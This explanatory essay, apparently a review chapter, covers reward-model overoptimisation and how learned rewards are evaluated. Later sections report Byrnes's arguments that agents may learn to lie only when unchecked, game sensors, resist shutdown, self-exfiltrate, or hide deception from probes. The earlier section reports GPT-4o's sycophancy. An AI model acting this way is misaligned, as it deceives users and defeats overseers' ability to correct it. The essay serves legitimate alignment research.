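Before the release, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though the company's hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they had some of the same weakness as the new reward. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

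By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the measured results look good.

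The company calls its explanation an early assessment. It reports no experiment that trained the same model without the user ratings, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but reports no evidence that it does so generally.

### KL penalties and ensembles

Most remedies for overoptimisation try to limit the damage when a policy moves beyond the reward model's data, but they don't correct human judgements that were wrong to begin with. For instance, people labelling new clips of the robot hand from the same camera angle would have made the same mistake again.

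The KL penalty is the standard remedy, but Gao and colleagues found that it only worked like stopping training early. With the penalty, PPO reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but no better gold score. The gold score levelled off sooner, so the penalty helps only if the developer knows roughly where the gold score peaks. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

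A KL budget that suits one method may not suit another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

An ensemble uses several reward models and treats disagreement between them as a sign of missing data. Suppose three models score one answer at 3, 2.5 and −1, and a second answer at 1, 1 and 1.2. Training the policy on the average score favours the first answer (1.5 against about 1.07), while training it on the lowest score favours the second (1 against −1). *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested both approaches. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that averaging brought only limited improvements in those tests.

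Wolf and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models trained in successive rounds. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, both the average and the lowest score did much better, and came close to the best method in the study. The models in each ensemble had trained on different data, so the result may not apply to ensembles trained on the same comparisons.

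Running several reward models also takes more computing time and memory. Comparing the scores from an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every model has learned from people's judgements to favour long answers, they will all score a padded answer too highly.

### Fresh labels

Developers can also ask people to judge the policy's latest answers and then retrain the reward model, so that its data keep up with the policy. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

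R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The gain from relabelling over k rounds is b·d·log k. The second round adds 0.69·b·d, and the fourth adds 0.29·b·d. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that each round continues from the previous policy.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of relabelling with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. After one round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed above that level even at high divergence. Improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

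Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds so far gave the best results. Part of this benefit came from having more data. But versions that kept the amount of data constant still did much better than a single round, so it also matters that the labels are recent.

Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the safest choice. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that rounds continue in this way, so the experiment supports their prediction of diminishing returns but not the formula itself. The models were also very small, and the labels came from the gold model, whereas real labels would have to be paid for in every round.

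*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model during training by giving it information from the policy's hidden states. The method relies on these states looking different when the policy is exploiting the reward. The paper illustrates this difference with eight overoptimised answers and eight normal ones, which is a small sample on which to base a general detector.

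### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

A *pessimistic* method lowers the estimated reward of an answer when the estimate is uncertain. Yu, Wu and Block do this with the prediction error from random network distillation (RND), which gave agents a bonus for unfamiliar states in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They subtract the error instead of adding it, and call the method *caution*:

1. The reward model reads an answer y to a prompt x. The numbers in one of its internal layers serve as the target, T(x, y).
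2. A smaller network, P, learns to produce the same numbers for typical answers, which the researchers sample from the language model.
3. The language model writes N new answers, and each one receives the score r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖², where r is the reward model's score.
4. The method returns the answer with the highest result.

Suppose λ is 0.8. An answer with a reward of 2.5 and a prediction error of 3 scores 0.1. A more familiar answer with a reward of 1 and an error of 0.4 scores 0.68, so the method chooses it. Unlike the predictor in RND when it is used in a game, this predictor stops training before the method is used. If it kept training on new answers, its error on strange ones would gradually fall, and so would their penalty.

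The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write up to 512 answers per question. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with the best result for any N before the slash and the result for N = 512 after it.

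| Choosing by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, penalising unfamiliar answers removed most of the decline and improved the best result by about three points. On the harder tasks, the penalty reduced the decline, but ignoring the reward model worked better. The reward model was so unreliable on BigBench-Hard that using it to choose among 512 answers gave a correct one only 1.7% of the time. These two results show that familiar answers were more often correct, but they don't show that a penalty can make a poor reward model useful.

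The choice of target also mattered. With a random network as the target, as in ordinary RND, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. Yu, Wu and Block conclude that the target needs features relevant to the task. Larger predictors matched the target more closely but gave slightly worse results, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

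In the laundry example, the wrong answer that caution moved from first place to 996th also failed to put its result in the requested format. Some of the method's improvement may therefore come from preferring the usual format, which would help less on open-ended questions.

Unlike an exploration bonus, caution also penalises a correct but original answer for being unusual. It can't detect an error that is common in the training data, so flattery would pass unnoticed if the language model's typical answers were already flattering. The experiments cover only the choice among finished answers, so it is still unknown whether the penalty would work during reinforcement learning, when the policy could learn to write bad answers that look familiar.

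## Can a learned reward be checked before an agent is trained on it?

The most direct test of a reward is to train a policy on it and judge the behaviour. But this takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may be caused by the learning algorithm rather than the reward. Developers therefore usually test a reward model on held-out judgements, which are comparisons they didn't train it on. If the model gives the preferred answer the higher reward in 75 of 100 pairs, its accuracy is 75%.

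*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why checking a reward model's accuracy on a test set isn't enough. Accuracy describes only the answers in that set, but training changes which answers the policy writes. It moves the policy towards answers the reward model scores highly, including those scored highly by mistake.

### A rare reply with too high a reward

Suppose a customer-service model can reply to a complaint in three ways:

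| Reply | Share of test data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Solves part of it | 49.95% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Falsely claims to have solved it | 0.1% | 0 | 1.2 |

The learned reward has an average error of 0.001 × 1.2 = 0.0012 and an accuracy of 99.6% on random pairs of different replies. Yet the policy that earns the most learned reward makes the false claim every time. Its *regret* (the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one) is 1, the largest possible.

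If the false claim were ten times rarer in the test data, the average error would fall to 0.00012, but the regret would still be 1. A low average error can't rule out high regret unless we also know how rare the rarest replies are. In a single choice, the regret is at most the average error divided by the share of the rarest reply, here 0.0012 / 0.001 = 1.2. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. Some of a language model's possible answers are so improbable that no realistic test could show that the average error is low enough.

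The error does more harm when the policy is optimised harder. If the starting model writes the replies in the proportions above, best-of-16 sampling picks the false claim 1.6% of the time and best-of-1,000 picks it 63% of the time. With reinforcement learning and a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the best policy makes the false claim in about 10% of replies, and with β = 0.02 it does so in 98%.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, reward errors on initially improbable answers have little effect if training is short enough. But the theorem requires the initial probability of those answers to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time.

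### Comparing two reward functions

In a benchmark, the designer knows the true reward and can compare it directly with the learned one, but subtracting one from the other is misleading. Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers without changing any decision. A very small reward and its negative are almost equal numerically, yet they rank every pair of policies in opposite order.

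Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that ignores these harmless changes. It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over a random action A and random states S and S′. To see how this works, take a reward that consists only of shaping, on two equally likely cells with potentials 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. Moving from the first cell to the second earns 0.9. The three averaged terms are −0.495, −0.45 and +0.045, so the total is zero, as it should be for a reward that makes no difference to the best policy.

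EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so differences in scale don't affect the distance either.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where the agent had to go around a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, using moves by a random policy, an expert policy or a mixture of both. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the same maze and in one with the wall in a different place. They designed one reward, "Mirage", to fool the test. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the agent's route, where it is higher than at the goal.

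| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return, same maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

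Mirage plays the same role in the maze as the false claim. It looked almost perfect when checked on random moves alone or expert moves alone, because these rarely or never came near the spot, but it produced the worst policy in the table. Checking it on a mixture of the two revealed the error because the expert moves led around the wall and the random moves then strayed from the goal.

The same weakness appears in EPIC's guarantee. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most a constant times K times the distance, where K depends on how much more often the optimal policies make any given move than that move appears in the test data. If a policy often reaches a state that the data almost never cover, K is enormous and the guarantee is useless.

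### What STARC guarantees

Even with good coverage, EPIC can miss a complete reversal of preferences. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Each flips a fair coin and pays 100 or −100, and machine A also pays 1 extra every time. The learned reward gets the coin flips right but credits the extra 1 to machine B. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.99995, so the EPIC distance is only 0.005, yet the learned reward always favours the wrong machine. EPIC's upper bound on the loss still holds, but it grows with the size of the rewards, about 100 here, so it allows a far greater loss than the 1 point per turn at stake.

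Skalse and colleagues developed STARC (standardised reward comparison), a family of distances that also average each action's reward over its possible outcomes before comparing, so the coin flips cancel. After the shaping step, A is worth 0.5 and B −0.5 under the true reward, and the reverse under the learned one, so the two rewards are as far apart as possible.

Skalse and colleagues measure loss against the range of true returns, from the worst policy to the best. For any given environment, they prove that there are positive constants U and L such that:

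- if the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, switching to it loses at most U × range × distance in true return;
- for some pair of policies, such a switch loses at least L × range × distance.

A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss. EPIC has neither property when loss is measured this way, and the EPIC distance between two rewards can be positive even when they rank all policies identically.

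However, a STARC distance applies to only one environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower limit on regret in every environment, because in some the agent's actions make no difference. EPIC doesn't use the environment's rules, so it can compare rewards for an environment that nobody has built yet.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movements, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it (whose actual distance is 0), 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates are in the right order, but they are too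 noisy to show that a reward is safe to optimise.

Both distances also require a true reward for comparison, and none exists for human preferences. Gleave and colleagues suggest checking whether rewards learned by different methods agree, but these rewards, like the members of an ensemble, may all share the same error.

### Benchmarks for language-model rewards

Developers have no true reward to compare with a reward learned for a language model, so they test the learned reward on answers whose quality is already known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five areas, the reward model must give its highest score to the one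 good answer among four, so random guessing scores 25%. For questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, it must score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

To test whether benchmark scores predict anything useful, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

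The benchmark was much less predictive for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model with PPO. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers hardly helped because they and the policy had started from different fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used with PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the highest-scoring reward model's training recipe, starting from a model in the policy's own line of development, rather than simply using that reward model as it is.

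They also reported the best version of each policy from any point in training. This is reasonable for comparing what each reward can achieve, but it doesn't show any later decline from overoptimisation.

Other work has found the same gap. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different numbers of reversed labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the others as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies that performed quite differently. For PPO, accuracy predicted performance best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*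 (2024) found that, among the best reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results in reinforcement learning.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Part of the gap exists because best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, while a policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. If one reward model gives them 1 and 0 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.5, both rank the answers correctly, but the basic policy gradient is ten times as strong with the first.

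*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. If the variance of those scores is v, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, for example one that gives nearly equal scores to every answer the policy is likely to write and spreads out only the scores of answers it never writes. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may barely distinguish another's answers.

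To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several rewards, all adjusted to the same overall scale. A larger reward model stood in for people's true preferences. One of the rewards was a compressed version of this true reward, with the same rankings but smaller differences between answers.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
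|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the data set's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first two passes through the data, training on one learned reward beat training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a learned reward's variance and −0.51 with its accuracy on the data set's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of them built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. Accuracy matters more as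 training continues, since the gains from a learned reward level off sooner than those from the true reward and can reverse.

It is less clear how far the result applies to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation within each group and so magnifies small differences in reward. Razin and colleagues used GRPO in some of their comparisons between policies, but not with the compressed reward.

An error in the reward model can even speed up learning. Suppose a policy writes a useless answer (reward 0) 79% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.6) 20% of the time and an excellent one (reward 1) 1% of the time, so the average reward is 0.13. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push towards an answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. The push is 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.094 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.87 = 0.009 for the excellent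 one, so the policy settles on mediocre answers first and may stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, training pushes the policy away from it and towards the excellent one.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

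### Testing the reward on the policy it will train

A developer can learn more by testing the reward model on the policy's own answers. Scoring a few hundred of them shows whether the rewards differ enough for the policy to learn from. People can then compare some of these answers, and checking the reward model's scores against their choices shows how accurate it is on the kind of answers the policy will give when training starts.

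To look for overrated answers, the developer can sample many more answers, sort them by reward and have people read the top ones. In the customer-service example, the false claim would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, and a more than 99% chance in 5,000. If only one reply in a billion contained the claim, this search would almost certainly miss it. A short trial run of reinforcement learning can find rarer answers, because it makes high-scoring answers more common.

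People should also rate what the trained policy does, since a policy can score well and still behave badly, as the flailing humanoids in BIRD did. But good behaviour in a trial doesn't prove that the reward is right. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A in every trial, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst option. They note that testing a reward's outputs can predict behaviour only in the situations tested.

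An agent can reach situations during training that no earlier test covered, so developers also need to keep checking as training proceeds. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two generative reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but regular tests of general knowledge, science, programming and instruction following showed that one policy was improving while the other collapsed. Such tests help only if they measure what is going wrong. OpenAI's release evaluations, for example, missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

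## Could human feedback and rewards from experience together guide far more capable agents?

People who rate an agent's behaviour usually do so before anyone knows how it turned out. A rater can prefer the more convincing of two diet plans without seeing whether either improves anyone's health. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this *prejudgement* and argue that it limits what an agent can learn, because a strategy the rater underestimates never earns a reward.

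They propose *grounded* rewards instead, which come from the measured consequences of an action. For example, a language tutor's reward could depend on its student's exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards, such as by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it. An expert who has only read the recipe has to guess how the cake would taste.

Silver and Sutton's main evidence that experience can take an agent beyond its human data is AlphaProof, which writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. They say it was the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker gives a verifiable reward that is almost never wrong, and nothing comparable exists for health or education.

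### A health assistant with two levels of learning

A single measurement is a poor substitute for a person's goal, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to choose and combine measurements. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might compute a reward from her resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant learns to raise this reward at the lower level, and the user's feedback adjusts the network at the upper level.

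Suppose the network scores each measurement by how much it has improved, and at first gives steps a weight of 0.6 and sleep and heart rate 0.2 each. The assistant is choosing between two plans:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long evening runs | +3 | −1 | +1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Short morning walks | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

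The assistant recommends evening runs. After two weeks the user says she is exhausted, and the upper level changes the weights to 0.2 for steps, 0.5 for sleep and 0.3 for heart rate. The assistant now gets more reward for recommending morning walks. A few remarks from the user have changed how thousands of sensor readings affect the reward, which is why Silver and Sutton expect a little human data to support a lot of learning without supervision.

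This is an outer loop that uses the user's satisfaction in place of the extrinsic return. One user can't give nearly as much feedback as the outer loop received in the grid worlds, so a practical system would probably have to learn from many users at once. Silver and Sutton sketch the idea without giving an update rule or an experiment.

They also present it as a safety measure, because a designer can gradually correct a bad reward as signs of human concern appear, though they say this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

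### Cheating the measurements

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that future AI will learn mainly from experience but thinks the plan for steering it would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that the assistant could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If this raised the step score by 20, the assistant would earn a reward of 12 under the first weights and 4 under the corrected ones, more than from either exercise plan. Removing steps from the reward would prevent this trick, but the assistant could still raise the sleep score by drugging the user.

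The upper level helps only if it has a good reward to choose. Byrnes imagines a network that can weight 100 different measurements. If a capable agent can exploit every combination, choosing between them better doesn't solve the problem. Including the user's feedback in the reward has the same weakness, because the agent could pressure her into giving good ratings. User ratings have already contributed to flattery in GPT-4o, without any such pressure.

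In practice, the user would notice the paint shaker and complain. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, David Silver similarly said that an agent responding to people's distress would change its goal before it had covered the world in paperclips. He added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes agrees that correction works today. Developers train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. It would then have a reason to behave well while people were watching and to make itself hard to switch off. Experiments have often produced failures like the one in the invented paint shaker example, but his claim that correction will stop working concerns agents that don't yet exist.

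### Not lying and not getting caught

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), also by Byrnes, explains why an agent might learn to hide its misbehaviour. He calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Almost all rewards in use are behaviorist, including those fitted to human comparisons. They can penalise a lie only if somebody or something detects it.

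For example, suppose the health assistant reports on the user's progress. An honest report earns a reward of 0, an uncaught lie earns 1, and a lie that a supervisor catches earns −10. The supervisor checks 10% of reports.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always lie | −0.1 |
| Never lie | 0 |
| Lie only when no check is coming | 0.9 |

An assistant does best by being honest if it can't predict which 10% of its reports will be checked. If it can, the same reward trains it to lie in the other 90%. A larger penalty for lying makes no difference, because an assistant that lies only in unchecked reports never incurs it.

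Supervisors could set traps by giving the agent fake opportunities to break the rules. Byrnes thinks traps are a useful check, but doubts that they can remove the agent's underlying wish to break them. A prisoner whom the guards have caught several times still wants to leave, and has only learned which ways out don't work.

He also rejects the hope that agents will learn "follow the rules" instead of "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" because it is simpler. Game-playing agents already learn rules with exceptions of this sort, such as avoiding the ghosts in *Pac-Man* except when they turn blue.

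The last step of the argument is the most speculative. Byrnes expects an agent that has profited from small undetected violations to favour large ones too. It might secretly copy itself onto the internet, since a copy that gathers money and computing power would help with almost any aim. He admits that training doesn't always find the strategy with the highest reward, so the argument is not a proof.

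The argument also applies mainly to agents that plan ahead with a model of the world, using algorithms nobody has invented yet. In 2025 he considered language models less dangerous because most of their abilities came from imitating human text. But he noted that models trained on verifiable rewards had often lied and cheated, and warned that more of this training could weaken the good behaviour they had picked up from people.

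### How good does the supervision have to be?

Comments on the post challenged two of these steps. One commenter pointed out that a reward covers actions over a limited period, so training reinforces a secret bid for power only if it pays off within that period, which makes the outcome possible but not certain. Byrnes replied that people plan over much longer periods than they have ever been rewarded over, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan.

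The same discussion raised the possibility of using AI assistants as supervisors. They could miss some things, as long as the agent, like the assistant that couldn't predict when a check was coming, can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Developers could start with an honest human supervisor and use each generation of trustworthy AI to help supervise a slightly more capable one.

Byrnes concedes that such supervisors might stop an agent from progressing from small deceptions to large ones. He still thinks the occasional undetected violation would teach it to want more. He compares the agent to a child who enjoys climbing play structures and decides to go into space. Adults can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but they would struggle to stop the child from wanting to go.

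Wolf and colleagues' results with fresh labels give the supervisors' side some support, but their gold model defined the right answer, so the policy couldn't deceive it.

Another option is to train the agent not to plan far ahead. In a method called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), an overseer rewards each step for seeming sensible, and the agent gets no reward for the step's later effects, so a secret plan that takes months to succeed earns nothing extra. Byrnes thinks this limits an agent too much. Silver and Sutton want agents to discover long-term strategies that people don't yet understand, and MONA would rule out much of this too.

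### Fitting the agent's aims too closely or too loosely

Even a reward without errors doesn't fully determine what an agent will aim for. An agent that plans ahead must judge a plan before receiving any reward for it, so it relies on a learned estimate of the plan's value, which may be wrong in a new situation. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

Suppose the health assistant has learned to value walking because more walking has always made its user fitter, and then she breaks her ankle. The reward network would give a low score for making her walk on it, but the assistant has never encountered this case and recommends a walk anyway. The low reward corrects the assistant's estimate only after the walk has harmed her. Byrnes worries most about irreversible mistakes of this kind, such as an agent copying itself out of the laboratory or rewriting its own reward.

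He links to published examples of misgeneralisation in AI, but finds the clearest one in people. Someone who has never taken an addictive drug may refuse it because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be highly rewarding to their brain, but they refuse it because of values they have learned. This is good for the person, but if an agent avoided its intended reward in the same way, its designer would have lost control of the agent's aims.

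More training brings the learned estimate closer to the reward but creates the opposite problem. *Reward Function Design* (2025), a collection of Byrnes's ideas, describes a dilemma. If training fits the agent's aims too closely to the reward, the agent will exploit the reward's errors. If training stops earlier, the aims depend on how the agent happens to generalise from its experience and on the order of that experience. The health assistant may learn about both broken ankles and paint shakers from the same extra training.

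Gao and colleagues' overoptimised policies show the first danger on a small scale, but in their case stopping at the right moment was enough to avoid it. Byrnes thinks stopping all learning is too crude for a highly capable agent and suggests pausing only some kinds of learning in some situations. He has no complete solution but thinks one probably exists.

### An agent that isn't sure what the reward should be

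The dilemma is less severe if the agent is uncertain about its reward. In an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. It treats the person's choices and objections as evidence about that reward.

This can give an agent a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the assistant thinks a new exercise plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Starting the plan without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the assistant proposes the plan and lets the user refuse it, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7, if she judges correctly. An assistant that is certain the plan is good gains nothing by asking.

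The protection therefore weakens as the agent becomes more confident, and that confidence can be misplaced. To interpret a refusal, the agent needs a model of how people make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't get one from observations alone.

A comment on *Reward Function Design* proposes something similar for ordinary rewards. It suggests that an agent that treated the reward signal as imperfect evidence of what is valuable would avoid irreversible actions, because it might later learn it was wrong. Byrnes replies that a reward is whatever occupies a certain place in the algorithm, and that whether the trained agent treats it as evidence depends on the details.

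Another suggestion, in the comments on Byrnes's post about scheming, is to subtract several times the uncertainty from the estimated reward. With a factor of five, a new plan with an estimated reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 1 scores −2. If a small, safe trial reduces the uncertainty to 0.2, the plan scores 2 and the agent can go ahead. This answers Byrnes's objection that penalising unfamiliar plans would prevent an agent from having new ideas. But, like ensembles and caution, the penalty can't catch an error that the agent is confident about.

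### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

If visible behaviour can't distinguish honesty from successful deception, a reward could depend on what happens inside the agent. Byrnes counts curiosity as one of the few existing rewards that do this. Two agents can enter the same room in the same way and receive different bonuses because one agent's network predicts the room better. But he says curiosity makes an agent harder to align, plausibly because it gives the agent something else to pursue. So a reward isn't safe just because it depends on the agent's internal state.

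He finds a more promising example in human social drives. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines a powerful being offering to give his spouse a bubble tea if he destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because just thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. A reward that depended only on behaviour and its detectable results would have nothing to penalise.

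Byrnes suggests how the brain might do this. Inborn circuits detect signs of other people, such as faces and voices. While those signs are present, a second system learns which of our thoughts go with another person's feelings. When nobody is there, it stops learning but continues to respond, so a thought about an absent friend's pain still hurts. This would be an example of the selective pause in learning that he recommends for AI, since we don't unlearn compassion by harming people we can't see. Pride may work in a related way, by rewarding us when we imagine how our friends would see us.

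These are hypotheses about the brain, and Byrnes has not turned them into a reward for an AI system. He hopes they will lead to a general principle for designing rewards that make an agent care about people. He warns that even then, an AI might feel compassion for other AIs and be indifferent to humans.

The engineering version would use a *probe*, a small network that reads a model's hidden states and estimates, for example, whether the model is planning to deceive. Training could then penalise a deceptive plan before the model acted on it, which might prevent some irreversible mistakes.

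The model could learn to hide deception from the probe. Suppose the hidden state consists of two numbers, and the probe has learned to associate a high first number with deception. A deceptive plan produces (0.9, 0.2) and receives a large penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model abandon the plan, or by changing the hidden state to (0.1, 0.9), which represents the same plan in the second number. Either change lowers the probe's reading by the same amount.

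A commenter on Byrnes's post makes this objection to any imperfect reward based on internal signals, because an agent that understood itself well enough could fake the signs of sincerity. The commenter still considers such a reward better than one based on behaviour alone. Byrnes partly agrees with the objection, and neither he nor the commenter cites an experiment on it.

Developers could retrain the probe as the model changes, but this would be another contest between a learner and its supervisor. They could also leave the probe out of the reward and use it only to inspect the model. Training would then not directly reward the model for evading the probe, but the probe would no longer help make the model honest.
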